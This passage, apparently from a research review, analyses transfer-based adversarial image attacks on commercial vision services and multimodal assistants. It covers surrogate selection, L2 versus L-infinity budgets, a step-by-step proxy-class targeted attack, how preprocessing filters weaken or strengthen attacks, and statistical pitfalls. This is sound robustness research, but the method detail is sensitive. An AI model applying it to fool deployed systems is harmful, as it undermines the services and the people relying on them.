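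Showing that a matching rate is significantly above zero is also an easy test to pass, because the rate can't be negative and a few accidental matches on every service would be enough. The regression doesn't correct for "wrong" labels that the service already gave the unaltered pictures. The results do not overturn the rule that a chosen label seldom transfers from a single surrogate.

### Simple and deep surrogates

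The advice to use a simple surrogate comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which defines a model's complexity by how much its loss varies. On a bumpy loss surface, an attack can get stuck on a peak that exists only in that surrogate, perhaps because of the particular pictures it was trained on. A smoother surface has fewer such peaks, so the attack is more likely to find a change that also works on other models. Demontis and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using much smaller models than modern ImageNet classifiers. When Mao and colleagues tried a two-layer network on their ten classes, it was right only about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

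The researchers could not feasibly measure the variability of the loss in large networks, so they compared depths instead. The three ResNet depths performed almost identically on the cloud services. Of the four pretrained VGG networks, VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within a tenth of a point of one another, but VGG-16 was 7.8 points better. In a separate test against a local VGG-16 model, ResNet-34 beat both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that the best depth is somewhere in the middle and depends on the task and the target.

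The ResNet results on the services show no such middle. The VGG comparison covers nine attacks and four services but appears to rest on one trained network per depth, so VGG-16's advantage may come from that particular trained copy rather than from its 16 layers. Training several copies of each network would settle this. Depth and variability of the loss are different properties, so a flat result for depth leaves Demontis and colleagues' explanation untested on these services. However, picking the shallowest network available did fail as a practical shortcut.

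### The VGG rule

Su and colleagues also found that images made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred well to all the other models they tested, while images from most other surrogates fooled only models in their own architecture family. They suggested that later designs built on VGG's plain stack of convolutions. Mao and colleagues compared ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 surrogates on the cloud services and found no dominant family. In their conference slides, they make the stronger claim that all the architectures have similar transfer rates.

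Other numbers in the study fit poorly with the architecture comparison. The regression on VGG surrogates implies that the pretrained VGG-16 averaged about 22% misclassification over all services and attacks. The comparable figure for pretrained ResNets trained on plain pictures is about 12%. The architecture comparison may have used a differently trained VGG-16, which would remove the contradiction. In that case, a surrogate's training could matter as much as its family, and three networks are too few to separate the two effects. The strong form of the rule is wrong, since ResNet images did fool the services, but the evidence is too weak to show that VGG surrogates have no advantage.

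### The pretraining puzzle

Using a pretrained surrogate instead of one trained from scratch lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points but raised the matching rate by 2.0 points, from roughly 5.6% to 7.6%, a large change for that measure. The pretrained surrogate was also about five points more accurate and had learned from far more pictures, as a commercial model presumably has. If pretraining had made the surrogate more like the target, both success rates should have risen, and if less like it, both should have fallen.

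Mao and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining may give the surrogate different class boundaries from the service's, which would hurt untargeted attacks. They suggest that a more accurate surrogate may also better capture which changes move a picture towards a given class, which would help targeted attacks. They did not test this hypothesis.

There are also simpler explanations. A better-trained surrogate may make more sensible mistakes, choosing a class that the picture already partly resembles, and the service might list that class even without the perturbation. The misclassification results could be due to the size of the changes. Su and colleagues found that smaller changes were enough to fool more accurate ImageNet models, so CW2, BLB and DeepFool may have altered the pictures less when they worked on pretrained surrogates. Checking the services' labels for the unaltered pictures would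 test the first explanation, and comparing the sizes of the changes would test the second.

Whatever the cause, the result undermines a common argument for trusting a public model as a stand-in for a deployed one. No single kind of similarity to the target raises every kind of transfer, and accuracy is a poor proxy for similarity.

The choice of training data mattered even less. Data augmentation had no clear effect, and adversarial training raised misclassification by about one point, which is close to what chance could produce. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related test on 68 defended models for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A surrogate's resistance to direct attack did not reliably predict how well its adversarial images transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack.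 Mao and colleagues call the interactions between depth, pretraining and data "highly chaotic" and recommend trial and error, but on the services those interactions together added less than half a percentage point to the variance explained.

### Confidence

Some attacks keep altering the image after the surrogate misclassifies it, until the surrogate assigns the wrong class with high confidence. In CW2, the parameter κ controls this by setting the minimum gap between the surrogate's raw score for the wrong class and its next-highest raw score. Su and colleagues found that a larger κ slightly improved transfer.

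Raising κ often did not improve attack success on the cloud services. When κ rose from 60 to 200, CW2's success rate on AWS did not improve, and the attack failed to finish on more of the pictures. Across all the attacks, success had no clear relationship with the raw-score gap, but it did with the gap between the corresponding probabilities.

The reason may be that raw scores have no fixed scale. If a two-class model gives scores of 4 and 2, the gap is 2 and the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Doubling every score leaves the labels unchanged but raises the raw gap to 4, so the model looks twice as confident. The probability gap grows only from 76 to 96 percentage points and can never exceed 100. A κ of 60 can therefore represent quite different levels of confidence on two surrogates.

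So confidence does seem to matter, and κ is a bad way to measure it. This evidence is correlational, because Mao and colleagues did not vary the probability gap while holding perturbation size fixed. Bigger perturbations may increase both confidence and transfer.

### Total change against largest change

The rule with the widest consequences is that a larger perturbation budget improves transfer, as Su and colleagues found. The budget is normally a limit on the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a picture with three values, changing one of them by 16 makes both norms 16. Changing all three by 16 leaves the L-infinity norm at 16 but raises the L2 norm to 27.7.

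On the four services, L2 size had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the misclassification rate, while L-infinity size had a correlation of at most 0.41. The two sizes have a correlation of 0.51 with each other, so a correlation of 0.8 between L2 size and the misclassification rate would by itself produce one of about 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.41 for L-infinity size. After removing the part that L2 size explains, Mao and colleagues found correlations close to zero for L-infinity size, between −0.04 and −0.07.

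The L-infinity limit may still matter. Most of the attacks reached the same limit of 0.1, so L-infinity size varied too little among them to explain much. Raising the limit also lets the L2 size grow. L2 size depends heavily on which attack made the image, so the correlation partly reflects the ranking of attacks. The researchers' one direct experiment, which used random changes of the maximum size, supports the importance of L2, but they kept only patterns that fooled the surrogate.

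Better support comes from public models. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) reports that, under the same L-infinity limit, attacks with larger L2 sizes transfer better, and that increasing a given attack's L2 size improves its transfer. When L2 size was also held equal, almost all the attacks performed the same. Some refinements of PGD had made changes about 70% larger in L2 size than the original PGD did under the same L-infinity limit.

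That casts doubt on several results above. FGSM takes a single step that uses the full budget, so its L2 size is close to the largest the limit allows, while PGD takes smaller steps that can partly cancel out. CW2, BLB and DeepFool are designed to keep their changes small. The attacks rank on the services in roughly the order of their L2 sizes, and much of FGSM's advantage may come from altering the picture more. A claim that one attack transfers better than another is therefore hard to judge without the L2 size of both, even if they had the same budget.

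### How far the figures reach

The 36,000 images per task come from only 200 photographs. The regression's standard error for Google's average, 0.4 points, measures variation between settings and is little guide to how results would differ with other pictures. If each photograph either always fooled Google or never did, the margin of error on 23.2% would be about six points either way. The true margin depends on how consistent the results were for each photograph. The photographs also cover only ten classes, a small sample of what people send to a labelling service. The researchers kept pictures that a surrogate misclassified even before they were altered. Altered versions of those pictures transferred at least as well as the rest in every comparison, perhaps because the originals were also hard for the services to classify.

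The surrogates also differed from standard public models. They had ten outputs and were trained on roughly 4,000 pictures, about 500 per class minus a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing. Apart from the local test of ResNet depth, the study does not report success rates on both a service and public models for the same images. It therefore tests whether laboratory rules hold on services, but it can't be used to convert a public-model rate into a service rate.

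Mao and colleagues used a generous perturbation budget of 0.1 and describe the experiment as a stress test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) says that even the usual untargeted test at 16/255 may overstate transfer, because distortion alone causes some of the errors. It adds stricter tests using targeted attacks at 16/255 and 4/255.

All nine attacks, however, date from between 2013 and 2017. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS, the strongest single-surrogate attack that transforms its inputs, averages 90% on the twelve models where FGSM averages 29%. The low averages on AWS and Aliyun are therefore not evidence that those services would have resisted a better attack. Researchers have since tried newer attacks on Google Cloud Vision.

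The study's two measures support Mao and colleagues' warning against ranking the services. Baidu looks three times as vulnerable as Aliyun by misclassification but only a third as vulnerable by matching.

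## Choosing public models whose results track a service

Zhao and colleagues reported success rates on both public models and a service for the same images, which Mao and colleagues did not. They tested 25 attacks, including some much newer than those Mao and colleagues used. They took 5,000 ImageNet pictures that their convolutional models all labelled correctly, altered them at a budget of 16/255, and tested the results on several public models. They also sent 100 altered pictures per attack to Google Cloud Vision. A tester can use their results to check which public models' success rates rise and fall with Google's.

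The 25 attacks are plain PGD and 23 refinements of the basic method, one of them in two versions. The refinements fall into five families:

- Gradient stabilisation carries information from earlier steps into the next one, so that a single odd gradient matters less.
- Input augmentation computes the gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the picture.
- Feature disruption attacks the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of only its final answer.
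- Surrogate refinement changes the surrogate itself, by retraining it or by altering how gradients flow back through it.
- Generative modelling trains a second network that turns any picture into an adversarial one in a single pass.

The surrogate was ResNet-50 or a modified version of it, except that four of the five generative attacks used the deeper ResNet-152.

### The same attacks on five targets

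These rows show how differently the targets can respond. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Attack | Family | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 55 |
| DI | Input augmentation | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 65 |
| AA | Feature disruption | 61.8 | 64.1 | 43.5 | 26.1 | 67 |
| RFA | Surrogate refinement | 77.7 | 68.7 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 77 |
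| GAP | Generative | 82.1 | 87.4 | 65.1 | 34.8 | 80 |
| TTP | Generative | 97.1 | 97.3 | 89.0 | 64.3 | 67 |
| GAPF | Generative | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 72.5 | 94 |

On DenseNet-121, DI beats AA by 37 points, but on Google it trails AA by two. DI and GAPF are almost level on DenseNet and VGG, yet 29 points apart on Google. Results on ViT do separate DI from GAPF, and RFA ranks near the top on both ViT and Google. But ViT results don't match Google's for GAP, which looks weak on ViT but is one of the best attacks on Google, or for TTP, which shows the opposite pattern.

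Correlation measures how closely each public model's rates track Google's across all the attacks. A value of 1 means the two sets of rates lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Rank correlation compares only how the two sets of rates order the attacks. The values below are new calculations from the published rates, and Zhao and colleagues do not report them.

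| Public model | Correlation with Google, all 25 | Rank correlation, all 25 | Correlation, without generative attacks | Rank correlation, without generative attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| VGG-19 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| ViT | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Transfer rates on Inception-v3 and ViT track rates on Google much better than those on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 do. The advantage is smaller for the ranking of attacks, which matters most to a tester choosing between them. The advantage doesn't depend on the generative attacks, which have the four highest rates on Google and could have produced a strong correlation by themselves.

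Inception-v3, a convolutional network like the surrogate, tracks the service about as well as ViT does, so the better model need not be a transformer. The transfer rates on Inception-v3 and ViT have a correlation of 0.91 with each other, so averaging them adds almost nothing (0.72).

Results on a public model can track Google's well and still predict its success rates poorly. The 25 attacks have an average success rate of 71% on Inception-v3 and 69% on Google, but using each attack's Inception-v3 rate to predict its Google rate gives an average error of 9.8 points, compared with 7.8 for guessing 69% every time. Google's rates have a much narrower range (55% to 94%) than Inception-v3's (44% to 99%), so Inception-v3's rates exaggerate the differences between attacks even when they put the attacks in the right order.

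### Why DenseNet and VGG do worse

The obvious explanation is saturation. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are similar enough that most of the attacks nearly always transfer between them. Sixteen of the 25 exceed 90% on DenseNet, but their rates on Google range from 59% to 94%. Several attacks score 99% on DenseNet, which leaves little room to tell them apart. No attack exceeds 83% on ViT, so there is more room for differences to show.

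Saturation makes small tests useless for comparing strong attacks, because 97% and 99% differ by only two pictures in a test of 100. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 pictures, so even small differences near the top are meaningful. Among the sixteen saturated attacks, DenseNet's correlation with Google is a respectable 0.61, and ViT's is 0.72. Among the other nine, where DenseNet's success rates have plenty of room to differ, its correlation with Google drops to −0.10, compared with 0.61 for ViT. These groups are small, but the results don't fit the idea that saturation is the main problem.

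The amount of change to the picture may explain more, as it varies among attacks with the same budget. Zhao and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the total squared change to a picture grows. From their figures, the typical change works out to about 10 pixel levels for PGD and nearly 16 for CDA, another generative attack, which succeeded 86% of the time on Google.

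Across the 25 attacks, PSNR correlates at −0.62 with success on Google, −0.56 with success on ViT, and only 0.06 with success on DenseNet. Google and ViT tend to fail more often when the attack changes the picture more. DenseNet, which resembles the surrogate, often fails after a smaller change if that change is well aimed. An attack's PSNR alone would therefore have predicted its success on Google far better than its success on DenseNet would have.

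Part of the correlation between results on ViT and Google may reflect ordinary sensitivity to damaged pictures rather than shared weaknesses. A noise control would have measured this sensitivity, but the test did not include one. Picture damage probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, which is still 0.54 after allowing for PSNR. Among the non-generative attacks, PSNR predicts Google's results only weakly (−0.35). MI, a gradient stabilisation attack, changed its pictures almost as much as RFA did, but succeeded on Google 61% of the time, compared with 77% for RFA.

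The predictions also depend on testing the public models and the service with the same images. Zhao and colleagues repeated the public-model tests at 8/255, where DenseNet is far from saturated and its rates run from 23% to 94%. The 8/255 rates barely correlate with Google's results at 16/255 (−0.06 for DenseNet and 0.14 for ViT).

Halving the budget changed which attacks were strong. RFA fell from 78% to 23% on DenseNet, because it uses a surrogate trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, and CDA fell from 99% to 45%. So a tester can't avoid saturation by measuring public models at a smaller budget and then sending a service images made at a larger one. Keeping the same images and adding a harder public model is better.

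### What 100 images can show

The sampling error on the Google rates is large. For a success rate p measured on n pictures, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 100, this gives about 9 percentage points either way. The margin on the difference between two attacks is about 13 points if each attack's pictures are a separate random sample. DI's 65% on Google is therefore no reason to prefer it to TI, a similar attack that scored 62%. GAPF's 94% is clearly better than either.

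Most of the non-generative attacks are too close together to rank with confidence. Their Google rates have a variance of 37 squared percentage points, and sampling error alone would produce about 22. Even a perfect predictor of Google's true rates should therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.63 with the measured ones. ViT's correlation of 0.71 is higher than that, so it is probably partly luck. If all the attacks used the same 100 photographs, the comparisons would be more precise and a perfect predictor should reach a higher correlation.

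There are also only 25 attacks. Treating them as independent gives a 95% range of 0.42 to 0.86 for ViT's correlation of 0.70, and −0.14 to 0.60 for DenseNet's 0.27. These ranges overlap, but both correlations use the same Google results, so testing the difference directly is more informative. Williams's test, designed for such cases, gives a probability between 1 and 2% that a gap this large would arise by chance. The evidence is weaker than that result suggests, because the attacks are not really independent. MI, NI and PI, for example, are three versions of one idea.

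The scoring adds another uncertainty, since any change to Google's top label counted as a success. If the service often reorders its labels, every attack's success rate would rise, with little effect on the correlations. But if stronger distortion causes more reordering, the rule would inflate the rates of the attacks that change pictures most, and a model that is sensitive to distortion would seem to predict the service's results better than it does.

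### An earlier test on Google

Zhu and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision with images made on ResNet-50 at 16/255. Their own method, the Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA), retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures more closely. An untargeted attack on this surrogate pushes a picture away from what its class normally looks like, and a targeted one pulls it towards another class. Such a change is meant to depend less on one model's peculiarities. The changes PGD made to the same picture on two different surrogates had almost no correlation, while DRA's were noticeably more alike.

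The researchers compared DRA with PGD and with Simple, an earlier attack meant for choosing the wrong label. Success rates are again in percent.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | 53.0 | 55.6 | 20.9 | 50.6 |
| DRA, untargeted | 98.3 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 86.6 |
| PGD, targeted | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Simple, targeted | 70.8 | 57.8 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
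| DRA, targeted | 87.8 | 94.2 | 75.9 | 48.6 |

Every public model in the table gives the same order as Google within the untargeted attacks and within the targeted ones. The gaps between attacks are so wide that this order is easy to match, so the agreement can't help in choosing between the public models.

The public models' success rates match the service's no more consistently than in the later study. VGG-19's rate is within three points of Google's for untargeted PGD, but 51 points too high for the targeted Simple attack. Inception-v3's rate is close for Simple, but 30 points too low for untargeted PGD. ViT's rates are 3.8% for untargeted PGD and 58.5% for untargeted DRA, both well below Google's.

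The test used 500 pictures, which cuts the margin of error to about four points for rates near 50%. Its untargeted scoring rule was also stricter, so the similar PGD results in the two studies, 50.6% and 55%, are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The two versions of PGD also differed in strength. Zhu and colleagues' version succeeded on DenseNet-121 56% of the time and Zhao and colleagues' 80%, although both used ResNet-50 and the same budget. Zhu and colleagues ran theirs for ten steps, while Zhao and colleagues ran most of their iterative attacks for 50.

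### Other services may need other models

Results from Google may not apply to other companies' services. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested nine attacks on four Chinese services. The table gives each service's remaining accuracy, in percent, under five of these attacks, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

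| Images | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.3 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 64.3 |
| MI | 44.8 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 25.0 |
| NI | 40.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 49.8 |
| VMI | 35.4 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| RAP | 22.6 | 20.6 | 18.8 | 47.2 |
| GRA | 25.3 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 34.2 |

The five attacks rank in roughly the same order on Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. MI is the strongest of the five on Huawei, though it is the weakest on Alibaba and Baidu. The Huawei result is unusual enough that the test is worth repeating. If it is right, no single public model can rank these attacks correctly for all four services, because the order differs between them.

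Wang and colleagues tested the same five attacks on public models. On VGG-16, the order from strongest to weakest is RAP, GRA, VMI, NI, MI, which is the same as Alibaba's order. On ViT it is GRA, VMI, RAP, NI, MI, which is Huawei's order if MI is left out. Some of the gaps are tiny (VMI and RAP differ by 0.2 points on Huawei), so this match could easily be a coincidence. Still, it is a reason not to assume that ViT is the right stand-in for every service because it did well on Google.

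Errors on unaltered pictures also make the attacks look stronger than they were. Tencent got 75% of the MI pictures wrong, but it also got 53% of the unaltered ones wrong.

Other recent service tests are often too small to rank attacks reliably. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) used 50 pictures that the services had labelled correctly before the attack. On Aliyun, the paper's own attack, FPR, succeeded on 80% of them and a rival attack, TGR, on 78%, a difference of one picture. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 pictures on Baidu and reports that its new method led by at least five percentage points, or about three pictures.

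Papers that introduce an attack also tend to report that it beats older attacks on both public models and services. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), the new attack beats the best older one by 4 points on Google, 3 on Alibaba and 5 on Baidu. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports better results than its baseline on Google's and Baidu's services. These results are some evidence that rankings on public models carry over to services, but researchers have an incentive to leave out a service on which their method lost. Zhao and colleagues compared existing attacks and had no new one to promote, so their table is more useful here despite its small Google sample.

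A public model that is easy to fool is a poor guide to which attacks will work on a deployed service. In a small case study in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), every attack fooled a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but only the paper's own attack also fooled all the commercial image-search services and AI assistants tested.

### Current practice on public models

The best attacks are now so strong that they score about the same on convolutional networks. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, eight of the best attacks score within three points of one another on VGG-16 but are spread over 52 points on ViT.

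| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 59.8% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% |
| P2FA | 97.9% | 43.7% |
| BPA | 96.9% | 41.4% |
| CDTP | 99.2% | 38.3% |

Strong attacks differ mainly in their success rates on the benchmark's transformers. Even ViT may not distinguish them for much longer, since OPS already succeeds more than 90% of the time against it. The benchmark includes no commercial service, so it can't show which model's results best predict success against one.

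A transfer rate is also specific to a particular version of an attack and a model. For example, CDTP and what Zhao and colleagues call CDA are the same published method. Both studies report 99.2% for it on a VGG network, but on ViT one reports 82.1% and the other 38.3%. The VGG rates are too close to 100% to reveal this 44-point difference, which may come from the generator's training, the surrogate or the ViT itself. Anyone forecasting from a published ViT rate would have reached opposite conclusions about this attack depending on which study they used.

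Attack settings can also reverse a ranking. Several input augmentation attacks average the gradient over many copies of an image, and more copies usually help. Zhao and colleagues tested images made on Inception-v3 against ResNet-50 and found that VT with 20 copies had a higher success rate than DI with one copy (68.6% versus 65.4%), but DI with 20 copies reached 76.5%. They recommend comparing similar attacks under equal settings and plotting success against the number of steps, because some attacks need more steps to reach full strength while others get worse if they run too long.

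Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before measuring anything, because a service accepts only image files, whereas some studies test unrounded numbers in memory. Wang and colleagues also recommend the updated pretrained weights in torchvision, a popular software library, because its newer ResNet models were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool.

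In Zhao and colleagues' tests, results on Inception-v3 and ViT tracked results on Google Cloud Vision more closely than those on DenseNet-121 or VGG-19 did. For a service that nobody has measured, it makes sense to run the saved images on several dissimilar models and see whether the same attacks do best on all of them. If they do, the ranking is a reasonable first guess. If they don't, a small trial on the service, using the attacks whose results differ most between models, will help more than another public model that resembles the surrogate.

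## Separating the causes of the gap

Even the public models that tracked Google Cloud Vision best were a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed there. A deployed service may use different training data and labels from a public model, process images before classifying them, combine several models, or have been trained on adversarial examples. Comparing the two changes all of these factors at once, so to find out what each contributes, researchers have to vary it while holding the others fixed.

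### Training data and labels

Models trained on the same photographs tend to rely on the same cues, including faint textures that people ignore, so a change that disturbs those cues in one model often disturbs them in another. Shared labels matter mostly for targeted attacks. An attacker who wants the label "snake" would normally push the picture towards the surrogate's snake class, which is impossible if the surrogate doesn't have one.

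Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, removed both kinds of overlap. They merged 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones and divided these into two sets of 15. They trained the surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on one set and six target models on the other. They used two splits. In the easier one, both sets contained dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the harder one, the surrogates' set had all the dogs, and the targets' set had all the cats and road vehicles.

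The attack works as follows:

1. Send ordinary pictures from the surrogates' classes to a target model and record its answers. Pictures of lizards, for example, often come back as "snake".
2. For each label the attacker wants, pick a surrogate class that the target tends to confuse with it. Here "lizard" becomes the proxy for "snake".
3. Alter a new picture so that the surrogates respond to it as a lizard.
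4. Check whether the target calls it a snake.

Step 1 uses the target's responses, so this is not strictly zero-query transfer. But most of the pairings were intuitive, and Inkawhich and colleagues think an attacker could guess them.

They tried two attacks with a budget of 16/255. TMIM, a targeted version of MI-FGSM, raises the surrogates' final score for the proxy class. FDA makes the activations in their intermediate layers resemble those of the proxy class. In a third test, they used ordinary ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on Places365, a separate dataset of 365 kinds of scene. The table gives some of the results, in percent, averaged over the target models.

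| Test | Label wanted | Proxy | TMIM, chosen label | FDA, chosen label | FDA, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier split | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| Easier split | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1 | 2.1 | 59.9 |
| Harder split | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| Harder split | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2 | 5.6 | 51.7 |
| Places365 | Shoe shop | Shoe shop | 3.5 | 80.8 | 94.8 |
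| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 2.0 | 59.5 | 88.9 |
| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 0.1 | 6.6 | 83.7 |

Transfer doesn't require shared photographs or labels. Across all the pairs tested, FDA produced the chosen label 33% of the time in the easier split and 21% in the harder one. These were favourable cases because the researchers attacked only the labels with the strongest proxies, yet the attacks still often failed.

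The amount of transfer the attacks lost is harder to estimate. No experiment compared the two splits using surrogates trained on the targets' own classes, which would have been the natural control. The Places365 test comes closest, because eight of its twenty chosen labels also exist in ImageNet. With the same surrogates and target models, FDA produced those eight labels 44% of the time on average and the other twelve 26% of the time. With so few labels, this gap could be due to chance. The rates for any error were much closer, at 89% and 84%.

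The number of labels may matter more for untargeted success. TMIM caused errors in about 27% of pictures in the easier split, where the target models had 15 broad classes, and in about 58% on the Places365 models, which have 365 narrower ones. The datasets and target models also differed, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of labels alone. Neither test had a noise control.

The attack success rate also depends on the test pictures. In the easier split, the attack targeting "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures and 32% of clothing pictures. An attack could therefore succeed at different rates against a service that receives mostly product photographs and one that receives wildlife photographs, even if both used the same model.

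### Preprocessing

Image services commonly resize or compress a picture before the model receives it. Either step can remove part of an adversarial change, and how much it removes depends on the pattern. Suppose that a service halves a picture's width and height by replacing each block of four pixels with their average:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
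| Original | 120 | 124 | 118 | 122 | 121 |
| Alternating change of 16 | 136 | 108 | 102 | 138 | 121 |
| Smooth change of 16 | 136 | 140 | 134 | 138 | 137 |

The alternating change and the smooth change both use the full budget of 16/255 and have the same L2 size. Averaging four pixels removes the alternating change, because two pixels rise by 16 and two fall by 16, but leaves the smooth one unchanged. Random changes of 16 up or down have a typical size of 8 after averaging. A noise control therefore has to go through the same preprocessing as the attack.

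Other filters remove other patterns. A 3×3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value among itself and its eight neighbours. On a plain grey patch, a perfect chequerboard passes through this filter unchanged, because five of the nine pixels always match the centre one, but 2×2 averaging removes it completely. The median filter deletes an isolated bright pixel, while averaging keeps a quarter of its brightness. A tester therefore cannot apply one standard reduction to a laboratory rate to account for "preprocessing".

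Jia and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements on commercial systems. They tested six multimodal assistants on the same 100 image pairs, and also put six filters between the attack and the assistant. The table shows the mean targeted success rates, in percent, of their own attack (IAU-FOA) and two older ones.

| Filter | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
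| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 55.7 |
| Colour depth cut to 4 bits | 77.8 | 60.5 | 50.8 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7 | 56.7 | 49.5 |
| ComDefend, a learned filter | 61.8 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| 3×3 median | 60.5 | 38.2 | 34.3 |
| DISCO, a learned filter | 58.7 | 38.2 | 29.7 |

The median filter lowered IAU-FOA's success rate by 25 points, far more than sampling error could explain. JPEG compression lowered it by only 5 points, which would be weak evidence on 100 image pairs, but the other two attacks also lost 5 and 8 points. IAU-FOA remained the most successful attack under every filter, but the median filter removed a larger share of the weaker attacks' successes, which widened the relative gap.

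This comparison is well isolated, but it measures only the effect of adding a filter. The 85.5% already reflects any resizing and compression the assistants apply, and nobody outside the companies can switch these off to measure the rate without them. A filter may also lower the score simply by blurring the picture, which makes the assistant's description less precise. Filtering the unaltered target pictures and scoring their descriptions the same way would show how much of the loss comes from blurring.

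Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) report a larger figure for preprocessing in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. They found that a single preprocessing step in front of a classifier made leading query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. These attacks repeatedly make small changes to an image and check whether the classifier's answer changes, so they waste a query whenever preprocessing erases a change. The factor of seven therefore doesn't apply to zero-query transfer. The paper also presents attacks that account for known preprocessing, which did better than attacks that ignore it.

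Preprocessing can even help an attacker. Some methods of shrinking a picture use only a small share of its pixels, so changes to those pixels have an outsized effect. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao et al., 2022) found that exploiting the scaling step made standard black-box attacks much stronger, and demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service with attacks that also used queries.

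### Why filters seemed useless in one large test

Zhao and colleagues reached a conclusion nearly opposite to the filter results on assistants. They tested three input filters on ImageNet models, which reduced colour depth to 2 bits, randomly replaced pixels with their neighbours, or randomly resized and padded the image. PGD succeeded 100% of the time against the first two and 98.2% against the third, and they concluded that such filters are generally not useful.

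Those rates are suspiciously high. The same PGD images fooled an unfiltered DenseNet-121 only 79.6% of the time, and a filter shouldn't make a model that much easier to fool. The network behind the filters was probably ResNet-50, the surrogate used to make the images, although Zhao and colleagues do not name it. Other results fit this explanation. With colour depth cut to 2 bits, PGD and all eight attacks that refine its gradients or vary its input images scored 100%. GAP, which used a ResNet-152, scored only 85.1%, and RFA, which used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, scored 81.7%.

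If so, the test shows that filters can't protect a model from an attack designed on that same model. Suppose a picture starts with a score of 1 and a model gets it wrong when the score falls below 0. The attack lowers the score by 6 on the surrogate and by 1.2 on a different model. A filter that removes 40% of the effect raises the surrogate's score from −5 to −2.6, which is still wrong, but raises the other model's score from −0.2 to 0.28, which makes its answer correct again. Transferred images often cross the threshold by a small margin, so filters are more likely to work on them.

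Papers can easily avoid this ambiguity by naming the network behind each defence, so that readers can check whether the surrogate and the target were the same. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong et al., 2020) does this, and lists Inception-v3 for all its ImageNet input filters.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of learned filters are more informative about rankings. NRP is a network that learned to remove smooth, large-scale changes. DiffPure adds fine random noise to a picture and then removes it, which destroys fine patterns more than smooth ones.

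| Attack | Unfiltered DenseNet-121 | With NRP | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| PI | 92.1% | 93.3% | 20.4% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 3.9% | 62.0% |

CDA, whose changes are mostly smooth, is the best of the three attacks with DiffPure, at 99%, and by far the worst with NRP, at 4%. The two filters may sit in front of different classifiers, so the columns don't compare the filters perfectly, but a difference between ordinary classifiers could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The three attacks on assistants kept their order under every filter, perhaps because they are similar. An unknown cleaning step can still reverse the order of attacks that produce very different patterns.

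### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several models. If three models vote and an attack fools each one independently with probability p, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

P(vote wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

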